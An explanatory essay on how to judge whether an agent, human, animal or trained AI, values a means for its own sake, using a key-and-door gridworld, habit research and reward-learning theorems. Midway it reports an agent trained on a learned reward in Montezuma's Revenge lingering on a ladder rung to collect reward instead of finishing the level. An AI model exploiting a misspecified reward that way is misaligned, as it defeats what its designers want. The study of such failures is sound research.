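# When persistence is mistaken for a terminal value: judging whether an agent still wants a means for its own sake

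## Means, ends and the argument from persistence

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, whether a person, a rat or a trained computer program. Something has *instrumental value* for an agent when the agent values it because the agent expects it to lead to something else the agent wants. It has *terminal value* when the agent values it for its own sake. Most people value money for what it buys, and freedom from pain for its own sake. A thing can have both kinds of value at once, and it can apparently pass from one kind to the other. For example, someone who saved out of need may keep saving long after the need has gone, and the neighbours conclude that this person now values money for its own sake.

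The neighbours are applying the *persistence criterion*, the rule that a means has become a terminal value if an agent still pursues it after it has stopped serving its end. The rule is natural, and people constantly apply it to each other, to animals and lately to AI systems. It is less reliable than it looks, because an agent can keep pursuing a means for several reasons other than wanting it for its own sake.

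### Two kinds of value

In a simple case, an agent stops wanting a means once it stops believing that the means leads to its end. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, describes someone who wants chocolate, knows that the supermarket has some, and pockets the car keys in order to drive there. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person no longer believes that the keys lead to chocolate, so they stop wanting the keys and take them back out of their pocket.

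Yudkowsky makes the distinction exact with the standard formula for expected utility, in which an agent picks the action *a* with the highest score:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*

U is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and it contains the agent's terminal values. P is the agent's belief about how likely each outcome is, given the action. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent's sister has pneumonia. U is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, and the agent believes that she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Penicillin does not appear in U. The agent values it only because it believes penicillin raises her chance of survival. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would stop valuing penicillin, though U would not change.

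A terminal value doesn't have to override all others. If saving the sister would somehow drop the Earth into a black hole, Yudkowsky would withhold the penicillin and grieve. It would be odd to conclude that he had only ever wanted her alive as a means, because he would be withholding it only because other things outweighed her life. Even when less is at stake, an agent can want something for its own sake and still forgo it if getting it would mean giving up too much else.

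### The key and the door

Suppose an agent learns to cross a small grid to a goal square. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. During training, a locked door blocks the direct route, and the key lies off to one side. The direct route would take 8 steps, while the route that collects the key takes 12. A tester later removes the door, and the agent still fetches the key.

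| Route | Steps | Total with the door locked | Total with the door removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the key | 12 | 88 | 88 |
| Direct | 8 | never reaches the goal | 92 |

The key is the means, the goal square is the end, and removing the door is the *withdrawal*, the change after which the means no longer serves the end. Fetching the key now wastes 4 points. But the key route still pays 88, just as it always did, so an agent that keeps to it meets no disappointment. (The example is close to real experiments: Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, removed the door from such a grid and saw a language model still pick up the key in 17% of runs.)

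Three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, describe what may be going on inside such an agent. Sutton and Barto (2018) define all three in the *Introduction* to their textbook. *Reward* is a number that the agent receives at each time step, and it defines success in the problem the trainer has set. Here the agent receives −1 for every step, +100 at the goal and nothing for the key. The trained agent may or may not end up wanting exactly what the reward measured.

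The value of a state, in Sutton and Barto's sense, is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect from there onwards. Values are therefore predictions of reward, which the agent has to keep re-estimating from experience. Stepping onto the key's square gives a reward of −1, like any other step, yet while the door is locked that square has a high value, because the agent regularly goes on to reach the goal. A *learned value* is an estimate that the agent has stored from past experience and does not recompute at each choice. Storing it saves effort, but it also means the agent can act on the estimate without representing why the key was ever useful. Yudkowsky borrows a programming term and calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a shortcut that a sensible agent discards when it stops matching the facts.

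*Planning* means choosing by considering possible future situations before experiencing them, which requires some way of predicting what actions lead to. An agent that plans, and sees that the door has gone, can compare 92 with 88 and leave the key where it is on the first attempt. We cannot tell from the training method whether an agent plans or relies on stored values. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers had given it no explicit model of its world, but the researchers could decode from its internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, watched it revise those plans, and steered its behaviour by altering them.

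### Why nobody can simply look it up

A programmer who builds an agent directly from the expected-utility formula can read its utility function, U, in the code. An agent trained by reward instead has weights, the many numbers that turn a neural network's inputs into its choices. Past reward has shaped those numbers, but none of them is labelled as something the agent wants for its own sake.

Weights can even give value to things that nobody rewarded. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the value of an object as a product of the object's features and the agent's weights. This implies that training on one goal also raises the value of other objects, and raises it more for objects that are more similar to the goal. A yellow key, for example, might gain a little value because it resembles a yellow goal square.

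At least one simple trial failed to identify networks' goals from their weights. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The networks did no planning, however, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the choice of classifier may be to blame. Bush and colleagues got much further by examining a network's activity as it played. Still, a network's goal need not be stored in its weights in a form that can be read directly.

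Watching an agent in its familiar surroundings doesn't show whether it wants a means for its own sake, either. In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, which fits a taste for vegetables as well as it fits a concern for her health. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove something more general. They describe a medical AI whose observed record fits two different internal models. Both models predict the same results for every treatment in the original setting, but they differ on which treatment is best once a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure. An observer who knows what the AI is trying to maximise still cannot predict what it will do in the new setting.

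The key example raises the same problem. While the door is locked, an agent that wants the key for its own sake takes the same 12 steps as one that wants it only to open the door. To tell them apart, a tester has to change something, and the obvious change is to remove the door.

### The argument, step by step

Written out with its premises, the persistence criterion runs as follows.

1. During learning, the agent pursued the means because the means led to the end.
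2. After the withdrawal, the means no longer serves the end.
3. The agent still pursues the means.
4. An agent that valued the means only instrumentally would stop pursuing it once it no longer served the end.
5. So the agent now values the means terminally.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The history of training usually supports premise 1, and the tester sets up the conditions for premise 2 and observes premise 3. Nearly all the risk of error comes from premise 4. It holds for an ideal agent that recomputes expected utility at every choice, has true beliefs and has nothing to prepare for beyond the goal square. For any other agent, it is an empirical claim that is often false.

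### Allport's evidence

The best-known early case for the criterion is psychologist Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). Allport argued against psychoanalysts and instinct theorists, who traced every adult motive to a few drives present from birth. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, so that any remaining bond is "historical, not functional".

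In Allport's everyday examples, "What was a means to an end has become an end in itself." A sailor first goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. A miser learned thrift in hard times and hoards more each year, even though times are now good. A good workman cannot do a slipshod job, even when his security and others' praise don't depend on his standards and the extra care costs him money.

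Mill had already made this point in *Utilitarianism* (1863), seventy-four years before Allport's paper. He observed that people come to desire money for itself, and that the desire to possess it can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. But he also distinguished desire from habit, which Allport's argument needs to do and mostly doesn't. Mill wrote that people also keep doing things from habit when they no longer desire them for their own sake, sometimes against their own deliberate preference. If he is right about habit, premise 4 is doubtful.

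Allport used animal evidence as well as anecdote, and that evidence shows both the appeal of the criterion and its weakness. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it after eating their fill. Other rats, trained on a long and difficult path, kept using it after the experimenter offered a short and easy one, even once they had learned the short one. This second experiment is the closest to the example of the key and the door, but Allport himself says that the rats kept to the long path only "for a time".

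In the most striking study, W. C. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves, and he repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. Allport concedes that the experiment doesn't show whether the rats kept the habit permanently. This is a large concession because, after a month, a fading habit looks the same as a permanent one. That point is central to David McClelland's 1942 reply to Allport.

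One item on Allport's list counts directly against the criterion. A mollusc that burrows and resurfaces with the tide will keep up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory with no tide. The behavior persists after the tide is removed, but hardly anyone would infer that the mollusc has come to value burrowing for its own sake.

The psychologist William McDougall also asked Allport why, if practised means turn into motives, perfected skills such as walking and dressing do not gain ever more driving force. Allport replied that only skills still being learned drive behaviour, and that a skill generally becomes just a tool again once it is automatic. This makes it harder to extend his principle to trained agents, because an agent that fetches the key flawlessly after thousands of repetitions looks much more like someone getting dressed than someone learning to dress.

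### What "useless" means, and what the criterion is for

The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "useless". The key may be useless in fact, because the door is gone, or useless in the agent's view, because the agent has realized that the door is gone. Removing the door guarantees only that the key is useless in fact, but premise 4 is plausible only if "useless" means useless in the agent's view, since nobody expects an agent to drop a means it still believes will work.

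Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, distinguish the two readings with causal diagrams that can represent either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be. In their example, Louis sets out to murder his uncle, but on the way he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend his uncle's death when he hit the pedestrian, because he believed they were two different people. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent's intentions can be inferred from its behaviour if it responds optimally to every change in its surroundings and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so, though learned agents rarely come close to meeting these conditions.

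People also use the criterion in two different ways. Some treat it as a definition, so that valuing the key terminally just means continuing to fetch it after the door has gone. The test then can't be wrong, but it gives strange results. It implies that the mollusc has a terminal value, and that an agent that hasn't noticed the missing door has one too, but loses it on looking up. The definition also misses some real terminal values. If an agent wants the key for its own sake, and having it is worth 3, the key route might be worth 91 to the agent and the direct route 92. The agent would then walk straight to the goal, and by the definition it wouldn't value the key terminally, even though it would fetch the key if the detour were two steps shorter.

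The other, more defensible use treats persistence as evidence. Terminal value is then one of several explanations for the continued fetching, and the tester asks how much better it explains the behaviour than the others do. A tester can use persistence this way and still agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that attributing a goal only ever measures how well a formal model fits a system, because the rival explanations still predict different behaviour when the tester changes something else.

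In each of the four main rival explanations, the agent wants the key only as a means. It may falsely believe that the door is still there and locked. It may be acting on a value it learned when the door was locked, which new experience reduces only gradually. It may not have tried the direct route since the door was removed, and so not have discovered that this route now yields 92. Or it may know that the way is open but pick up the key in case there is another locked door further on.

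## Setting up a persistence test and weighing its result

Even a long record of the agent's ordinary choices may not show what it wants, so a tester may still need to remove the door. Marklund and colleagues prove that one standard method of inferring goals from choices mistakes means for ends even with unlimited data.

### Why more observation does not help

The method is *reward learning*, in which a program infers what a person wants from the person's choices. The person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The program then looks for the reward function, a number for each state, that best explains the picks. It usually assumes that the person adds up the reward shown in each clip and tends to prefer the larger total:

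P(choose clip 1) = σ(reward in clip 1 − reward in clip 2)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, and a large positive difference into a probability close to 1.

But people also care about what happens after a clip ends. Someone who watches a player pick up a key is already thinking about the door. Marklund and colleagues suppose that the person scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward shown in the clip plus the value of its last state, meaning all the reward the person expects from then on. They take this rule from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024). *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge an unfinished clip by imagining how it will probably end. People can prefer a clip that has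 earned nothing so far, but the preference may reverse if they expect the clip to end badly.

Suppose the door is locked and the key lies 5 steps from the start and 7 from the goal. From the square next to the key, the agent can step onto the key, which leaves 7 steps to go, or step away from it, which leaves 9. Either step costs 1, so the two clips show the same reward, but the value of the last state is 93 in the first clip and 91 in the second. A person who chooses by bootstrapped return picks the first clip with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. The program assumes that only the reward inside the clips matters, so it can explain this preference only by wrongly assigning the key's square 2 more points of reward than the other square.

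Marklund and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 2. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons together link all the states. Then, as the data grow without limit, the learned reward becomes the value function plus a constant. As in the example, the reward of the shared starting state cancels. Because σ assigns a different probability to each difference, the learned rewards of any two compared states must differ by exactly as much as their values do. Chaining the comparisons extends this to every pair of states.

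The theorem does depend on the mismatch between how the person chooses and how the program assumes the person chooses. With longer clips, the standard method recovers a blend of reward and value. Marklund and Van Roy show that a program that assumes the right rule can recover the person's goals whatever the person believes. This seems possible because, in the formula, the expected future cancels out when two clips end in the same state, so the choice depends only on the reward along the way. But such a comparison is already a small withdrawal, since the person judges the means where it makes no difference to what follows.

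Someone testing a trained agent is usually worse off because they have only its actions to go on. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may take stronger assumptions when the evidence is actions rather than choices between clips. The theorems that do recover goals from actions need behaviour from several environments.

### What the mistake can cost

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much harm the confusion can do. The states are a common state with a reward of 0, an "instrumental goal" with a reward of −1, and a "terminal goal" with a large reward, *M*. At each step the agent chooses to move or to stay. Moving from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with only a small probability, ε. Moving from the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal, and the agent always returns to the common state after that. The person wants the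 highest possible average reward per step.

With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values used in one of the paper's diagrams, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It collects 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the highest possible average. The lowest is −1, which an agent gets by moving to the instrumental goal and staying there forever.

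Now suppose an observer learns the rewards from the person's choices and ends up with the values instead. If we set the common state to 0, their formulas give these numbers:

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

By the learned rewards, going round the cycle earns about 2.1 per step, while sitting at the instrumental goal earns 16.8. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore sits at the instrumental goal, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. (With ε at 1/15, this happens whenever *M* is above about 1.08.)

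This can happen even when the observer is only partly confused. With the same numbers, a learned reward that is 13% value and 87% true reward is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. By Theorem 1, however small the share of value in the blend, the worst outcome follows if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

The theorems about the worst outcome cover only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often return to the most rewarding states but can easily linger on the way to them. They cite the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. In work by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there indefinitely. The level ends once the player completes it, but the agent could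 keep collecting reward on the top rung.

### Designing the test

So the tester has to change something, and should settle five things before looking at any results. For the key, they might be:

1. **The means:** having the key.
2. **The end:** reaching the goal square.
3. **The withdrawal:** removing the door.
4. **The cost of pursuit:** 4 points, the price of the detour.
5. **What counts as persisting:** fetching the key in at least half of the first 20 runs without the door.

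Identifying the means is harder than it looks. During training, the agent always walked into the same corner of the grid to pick up the key, so an agent that still heads there may want to reach the corner rather than the key. The tester can check by moving the key in some runs.

A tester can also misidentify the end, usually by picking one too close to the action. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, imagine Tom, who drinks a beer every day after work. He may keep drinking it after he stops caring about the taste, because the beer is part of enjoying his evening. A tester who assumed the taste was the end would spoil the taste, see Tom drink the beer anyway, and wrongly conclude that he wants beer for its own sake.

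The cost matters because persisting is sometimes just sensible. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use a standard measure of how much an action helps:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If ΔP falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and acting has no downside, anyone who wants the outcome should act as often as before. Molinero and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study of obsessive-compulsive disorder by Vaghi and colleagues, in which patients kept responding more than healthy volunteers did, but mainly in periods when responding still helped a little. In their own tests, Molinero and colleagues lowered ΔP to −0.3, so that every response reduced the chance of a reward.

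For the key, ΔP is 1 while the door is locked, because the agent always reaches the goal with the key and never without it. Once the door is gone, ΔP is 0, and fetching the key is a mistake only because it wastes 4 points. If steps lost no points, persistence would not show whether the agent wants the key for its own sake. But a high penalty can deter even an agent that does. I expect the most useful test would be to vary the penalty, say from 2 points to 4 to 8, and record when the agent stops fetching the key.

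The threshold for persisting also needs care, as *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers reused an index from earlier studies. People pressed keys for two rewards, and the experimenters then made one undesirable. The index measures how much more their pressing fell for that reward than for the other, and a score near zero suggests that the person did not adjust. Suppose one person goes from 3 presses a second to 1 for the undesirable reward, and another goes from 0.2 to none, while neither changes their pressing for the other reward. The first scores 2 and the second only 0.2, so the person who stopped completely looks like the one who persisted. The researchers found real participants who never pressed for the undesirable reward during the test and still landed in the "insensitive" group.

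A ratio avoids this error. Molinero and colleagues divide the response rate in training by the sum of the rates in training and test, which gives 0.5 for someone whose rate doesn't change and 1 for someone who stops responding. The two people above would score 0.75 and 1.

Even with a good measure, a tester can mistake "no detectable change" for "no change". Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, make this criticism of much of the research on habits, which infers a habit when a treated group does not differ from a control group. The groups may instead fail to differ because the animals are confused or forgetful. A tester should therefore decide beforehand how large a drop would count as stopping, and run enough trials to detect a drop of that size.

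### Three kinds of withdrawal

Removing the door is only one way to make the key useless. A tester can break the connection between means and end at three points, and psychologists have studied all three.

| Withdrawal | With the key | In research on animals and people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent no longer wants the end | Teach the agent, in a grid with no door or key, to avoid the goal square | *Outcome devaluation*: make a food sickening, then see whether the animal still works for it |
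| The means no longer leads to the end | Remove the door | *Contingency degradation*: deliver the reward at least as often without the response |
| The agent already has the end | Let the agent reach the goal, then leave it in the grid with the key in reach | *Contrafreeloading*: offer free food beside food that takes work |

**The agent no longer wants the end.** *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes the classic experiment by Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with a drug that caused nausea. When he returned the animals to the lever, he delivered no food, so they could not learn anything new about the lever's effects. Animals with moderate training pressed less, but those that had trained long after mastering the task kept pressing.

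Even after this withdrawal, the agent may still want the end. Smokers who have just had a cigarette will still work for more, and Eder and Dignath point out that these smokers know the craving will return. In two of their experiments, people worked for lemonades, one of which had been spoiled with a bad-tasting additive. In the first, people had to drink their winnings right after each block of the test, and a cue associated with the spoiled lemonade no longer made them work harder for it. In the second, they could take the bottles away instead, and the cue's effect disappeared at first but came back in the second block.

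Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tried to close this gap by using money. Their 107 participants earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both worth cash, until a message announced that gold would now reduce their winnings. After that, 71 participants clearly adjusted their behaviour. The other 36 adjusted less and rated gold as more pleasant than the first group did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. The researchers then reanalysed two earlier studies that had devalued food by letting people eat their fill, and again found that people whose liking for the food had fallen less also changed their behaviour less. The correlations were modest (0.20 to 0.32 across the three datasets), so failed devaluation probably accounts for only some of the persistence. These results are still a good reason to check each individual, since a group average can fall while some members want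 the reward as much as ever.

Devaluation is even harder with a trained program. A rat that has been sick avoids the food, but changing the goal's reward from 100 to −100 in the code does not affect a network that has finished learning. The tester has to retrain the network, which may also change how it responds to the key, especially if the key resembles the goal.

**The means no longer leads to the end.** This withdrawal leaves the end as attractive as before, so the tester doesn't have to change what the agent wants, but the agent has to notice that the means has stopped working. In the first of three experiments by Molinero and colleagues, 50 students learned over three days that pressing a key often produced coins. The researchers then made coins more likely when the students did nothing. On average the students noticed, and their response rate fell from about 0.9 per second to below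 0.4. It fell just as far for a response they had practised in 24 blocks as for one they had practised in 6. But individuals differed widely, and those who kept pressing tended to be those who still believed that pressing worked. Molinero and colleagues conclude that these people were pursuing the coins rather than acting out of habit.

The first two withdrawals can give different results for the same animal. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures did not adjust when the connection between response and food was broken, but adjusted normally when the food lost its value. Using only one of the two tests would give a misleading picture of those rats.

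Animals often work for food even when they already have free food. *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* (2025) lists reports of this in rats, pigeons, pigs, macaques and maned wolves, among others. It also describes captive grizzly bears that spent more time opening boxes of food than eating food left in the open. By the persistence criterion, these animals want to work for its own sake.

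There are at least two other explanations. One is that an animal that works for food also learns where to find it, which is useful if the free supply runs out. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload* (2024) notes that, if this is right, animals that don't depend on unpredictable food should be less inclined to work for food they could get free. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* (2020) discusses this explanation along with a second, that animals need to control their surroundings and find success at a task rewarding in itself. Both may be true. Hunger offers a partial check, because if the first explanation is right, a hungrier animal should spend less effort on gathering information and more on eating.

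For the key agent, the same withdrawal doesn't establish whether one visit to the goal is enough. The key could still bring the agent more if a second visit would earn another 100 points, or if the agent has learned to expect a new locked door after each success.

### Ends the tester did not name

If goats work partly for the sense of control, food was never their only end. The same thing can happen in any of the three withdrawals. The tester removes the end they had in mind, but the means still serves another, so the agent keeps pursuing the means without valuing it for its own sake.

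People in experiments have many other ends. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that some participants keep pressing because they are bored and the alternative is to do nothing, or because they think more rewards mean a better performance. Someone who wants the experimenter's approval might do the same. A trained agent can also have a second end. Suppose the grid also contained a moving hazard that never entered the key's corner. The agent might have learned to go there to stay safe, and it would keep going there after the door was gone.

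De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) argue in *Kicking the habit* that a test for habits is valid only if it is sensitive enough and targets the outcomes that might actually control the behaviour. They ran three experiments modelled on earlier studies that had reported habits, but tested different outcomes. In each experiment, they found that people knew about outcomes that could have been controlling the supposedly habitual behaviour. This shows that a second end was available, but not that people were pursuing it.

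The objection can be pushed too far. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who heads for his usual entrance although he knows that builders have closed it. A critic could say he has a leftover goal of using the old door. But if a researcher rules out that goal, the critic can keep proposing others. Wood and colleagues conclude that the idea that goals drive all behaviour is unfalsifiable in practice, and they quote De Houwer himself acknowledging that the argument creates an "irrefutable claim".

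A critic who attributes the agent's persistence to a second end should have to name that end. Wood and colleagues observe that people pursue goals flexibly. For example, someone who is hungry and wants comfort might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie. If the critic has named the right end, the agent should likewise switch when the tester offers an easier way to reach it. If the agent fetches the key to avoid a hazard, it should stop when the tester removes the hazard. If it carries on, that explanation has failed, and the critic has to name another.

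At some point the second end may stop being separate from the means. Suppose someone proposes that the agent fetches the key for the satisfaction of having fetched it, which nothing else could provide. We could not then test the proposal by offering the agent a substitute, and it is hard to see how the proposal differs from saying that the agent values fetching the key terminally.

### Weighing the result

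Suppose the tester has done all this and the agent still fetches the key. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which this should change the tester's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds, before the test, that the agent values the key terminally and not just instrumentally. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable persistence is if the value is terminal than if it is only instrumental. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements of any agent.

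This example assumes a prior probability of 0.2 that the value is terminal, which is odds of 1 to 4. It also assumes that an agent with a terminal value persists 95% of the time, which leaves some room for accidents and for agents that want the key only slightly. If an agent with an instrumental value persists 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The posterior odds are then 19 to 4, a probability of 0.83. In a thousand such agents, 190 of the 200 with a terminal value would persist, along with 40 of the other 800, so the persistence criterion works quite well on these figures.

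The 5% figure puts a number on premise 4 of the argument from persistence, and it is much too low if the rival explanations are common. Suppose that an agent with an instrumental value has a 0.3 chance of persisting because it falsely believes the door is still there, 0.3 because its learned value is slow to fade, 0.2 because it has never tried the direct route, and 0.15 because it is keeping the key in reserve. If these causes are independent, the chance that none of them makes it persist is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 0.33, so the agent persists about 67% of the time. Now 190 agents with a terminal value persist alongside about 533 without one. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.4, and seeing the agent fetch a useless key raises the probability that it has a terminal value only from 0.2 to 0.26.

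Independence is itself a guess. An agent that relies on stored values, for instance, may also be one that rarely tries anything new. The same four chances give different answers depending on how much they overlap:

| How the four explanations combine | Instrumental agents that persist | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap as much as possible | 30% | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| They are independent | 67% | 1.4 | 0.26 |
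| They never overlap | 95% | 1.0 | 0.20 |

In the last row, persistence is no evidence at all.

The result is more informative when the agent stops. With the independent figures, an agent that leaves the key behind has only about a 4% chance of valuing it terminally, down from 20%. This depends on the detour being short enough that agents with a terminal value nearly always take it. If it were so long that only 60% of them did, and the other figures stayed the same, the likelihood ratio for persistence would be 0.9, and fetching the key would be slight evidence against a terminal value.

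Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that wrongly believes the door is there on the first run may well believe it on the second, so repeated runs of one agent aren't independent, and the tester can't multiply their likelihood ratios together. Making agents with a terminal value persist more reliably wouldn't help much. Even if every one of them fetched the key, the ratio would rise only to 1.5 and the posterior to 0.27. To learn much from persistence, the tester has to bring down the 67% by finding out whether each of the four explanations applies to the agent being tested.

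## Checking what the agent believes about the payoff

An agent acts on the payoff it expects, which may differ from the actual payoff. If it falsely believes that the door is still locked, it has good reason to fetch the key whether or not it cares about the key itself. Even if it thinks the door is almost certainly gone, the detour to fetch the key may still be worthwhile by its own estimate.

### How little doubt it takes

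Let *p* be the agent's *credence* that the door is still locked, meaning the probability that the agent assigns to it. The key route pays 88 either way. On the direct route the agent spends 8 points on steps and collects the 100 only if the door has gone, so its expected payoff is:

100 × (1 − *p*) − 8 = 92 − 100*p*

The key route is better whenever 88 is more than 92 − 100*p*, which simplifies to:

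100*p* > 4

The agent loses 100 if it arrives at a locked door without the key, and 4 if it makes the detour to fetch the key. So it should fetch the key whenever it thinks the chance that the door is locked is above 4%.

| Credence that the door is still locked | Expected payoff through the key | Expected payoff of the direct route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88 | −8 | Key |
| 50% | 88 | 42 | Key |
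| 5% | 88 | 87 | Key |
| 4% | 88 | 88 | Either |
| 1% | 88 | 91 | Direct |

An agent that is 95% sure the door is gone still fetches the key, just as a person who is 95% sure a colleague left the office unlocked will usually still bring the keys.

The threshold depends on how many points the agent loses if it is wrong. Suppose an agent that finds the door locked can go back for the key, for a total of 20 steps. It then scores 80 points instead of 92, a loss of only 12, and the threshold rises to 4/12, or 33%. An agent with a 5% doubt that the door has gone would now walk straight to the goal. An agent that is sure the door has gone, but values the key itself at more than 4 points, would still fetch it. A tester can therefore make persistence more informative by letting the agent turn back.

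When pursuing the means has no downside, any doubt that the payoff is gone is reason enough to continue. Molinero and colleagues made a similar point about people who keep pressing a key when pressing has no downside and still helps a little. Many laboratory tests come close to this, since a key press takes almost no effort.

A small doubt can also look like a terminal value. When the goal is worth 100 points, an agent with a 5% credence that the door is locked will fetch the key if the penalty for the detour is less than 5 points. So will an agent that is certain the door is gone but values the key itself at 5 points. Varying the penalty can't separate these two agents, but varying the worth of the goal can. If the goal is worth only 40 points, a 5% doubt justifies a penalty of at most 2 points, so the first agent skips a detour with a 4-point penalty while the second still makes it. To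 use this test on a trained network, the tester would have to train it with goals that visibly differ in worth.

### How an agent comes to hold the wrong belief

Sometimes the agent can't tell that the door has been removed when it chooses its route. Suppose it sees only the few squares around it and has to turn off towards the key before the doorway comes into view. It then chooses on the same evidence it had in training. The tester can fix this by letting the agent see the open doorway before it chooses.

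An agent can also receive the news and misunderstand it. A person may skim an instruction or apply it to the wrong reward. A network trained only on locked doors may respond to an empty doorway as it would to a locked door, because nothing in its training required it to treat them differently.

Finally, an agent may understand the news but doubt that it is true, which can be reasonable. Suppose that after thousands of runs the agent is 99.9% confident that the door is locked on any given run, and then a message tells it that the door is gone. If such messages are right 99% of the time, by Bayes' rule the agent should still be about 91% confident that the door is locked. To bring its credence below 4%, it would need evidence about 24,000 times more probable if the door is gone than if it isn't. Walking through the open doorway a few times would help, though an agent that relies on stored values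 may be slow to learn even from that.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, taught 74 students to cancel an electric shock to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal within three-quarters of a second of a warning signal. They then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student that this wrist would receive no more shocks, and went on showing the signals for both wrists. A student who kept pressing for the disconnected wrist might have been acting out of habit, or might not have entirely trusted the experimenters and kept pressing because it took little effort to guard against a shock.

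De Wit and colleagues therefore asked each student to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they had been that the signal no longer meant a shock. This was a good question, but a high rating doesn't by itself show that pressing was unreasonable. A student who answered 95 still had some doubt, and if they disliked shocks and didn't mind pressing pedals, they could sensibly press every time.

### The dispute over snacks and gold bars

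Psychologists are arguing about whether people who persisted in a well-known test had really taken in that a snack had lost its value. In the original experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), people pressed keys to earn two snacks, ate one until they had lost their appetite for it, and then went back to the keys. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were full of, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. This seemed to be the same effect Adams had found in overtrained rats, but it came from only 31 people, and de Wit and colleagues failed twice to reproduce it.

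Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, repeated the experiment in four laboratories with 306 participants. Again, the amount of training made no clear difference. On average, people pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, which suggests that they were pursuing the food rather than acting out of habit. However, most of this effect came from the 94 participants who clearly changed their behaviour. The other 212 changed it little or not at all, and they made up 68% of those who had trained for one day and 71% of those who had trained for three.

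Pool and colleagues suggest that the task builds habits very quickly. If most people already have a habit after one day, two more days can't add much. They point out that a reward became available every 10 seconds on average however fast people pressed, and that such schedules produce habits quickly in rodents. They also have some evidence from the 199 participants who completed questionnaires about stress, anxiety and impulsivity. Longer training did make behaviour less sensitive to the loss of appetite among people with little anxiety and worry, while people with a lot were already insensitive after the shorter training.

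Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, found much the same pattern in 123 people who did the task in a brain scanner, and also interpreted it as rapid habit formation. But they noted that participants most likely knew they didn't have to eat what they won, that pressing a button took almost no effort, and that the alternative was to stare at a motionless image. They accept that some people may have kept pressing for these reasons, which would make their behaviour deliberate.

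Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that many of the persistent participants still wanted the snack. Pool and colleagues had checked that people's liking for it fell on average at each site, but they sorted individuals by behavior without first establishing that the snack had lost its appeal for each of them.

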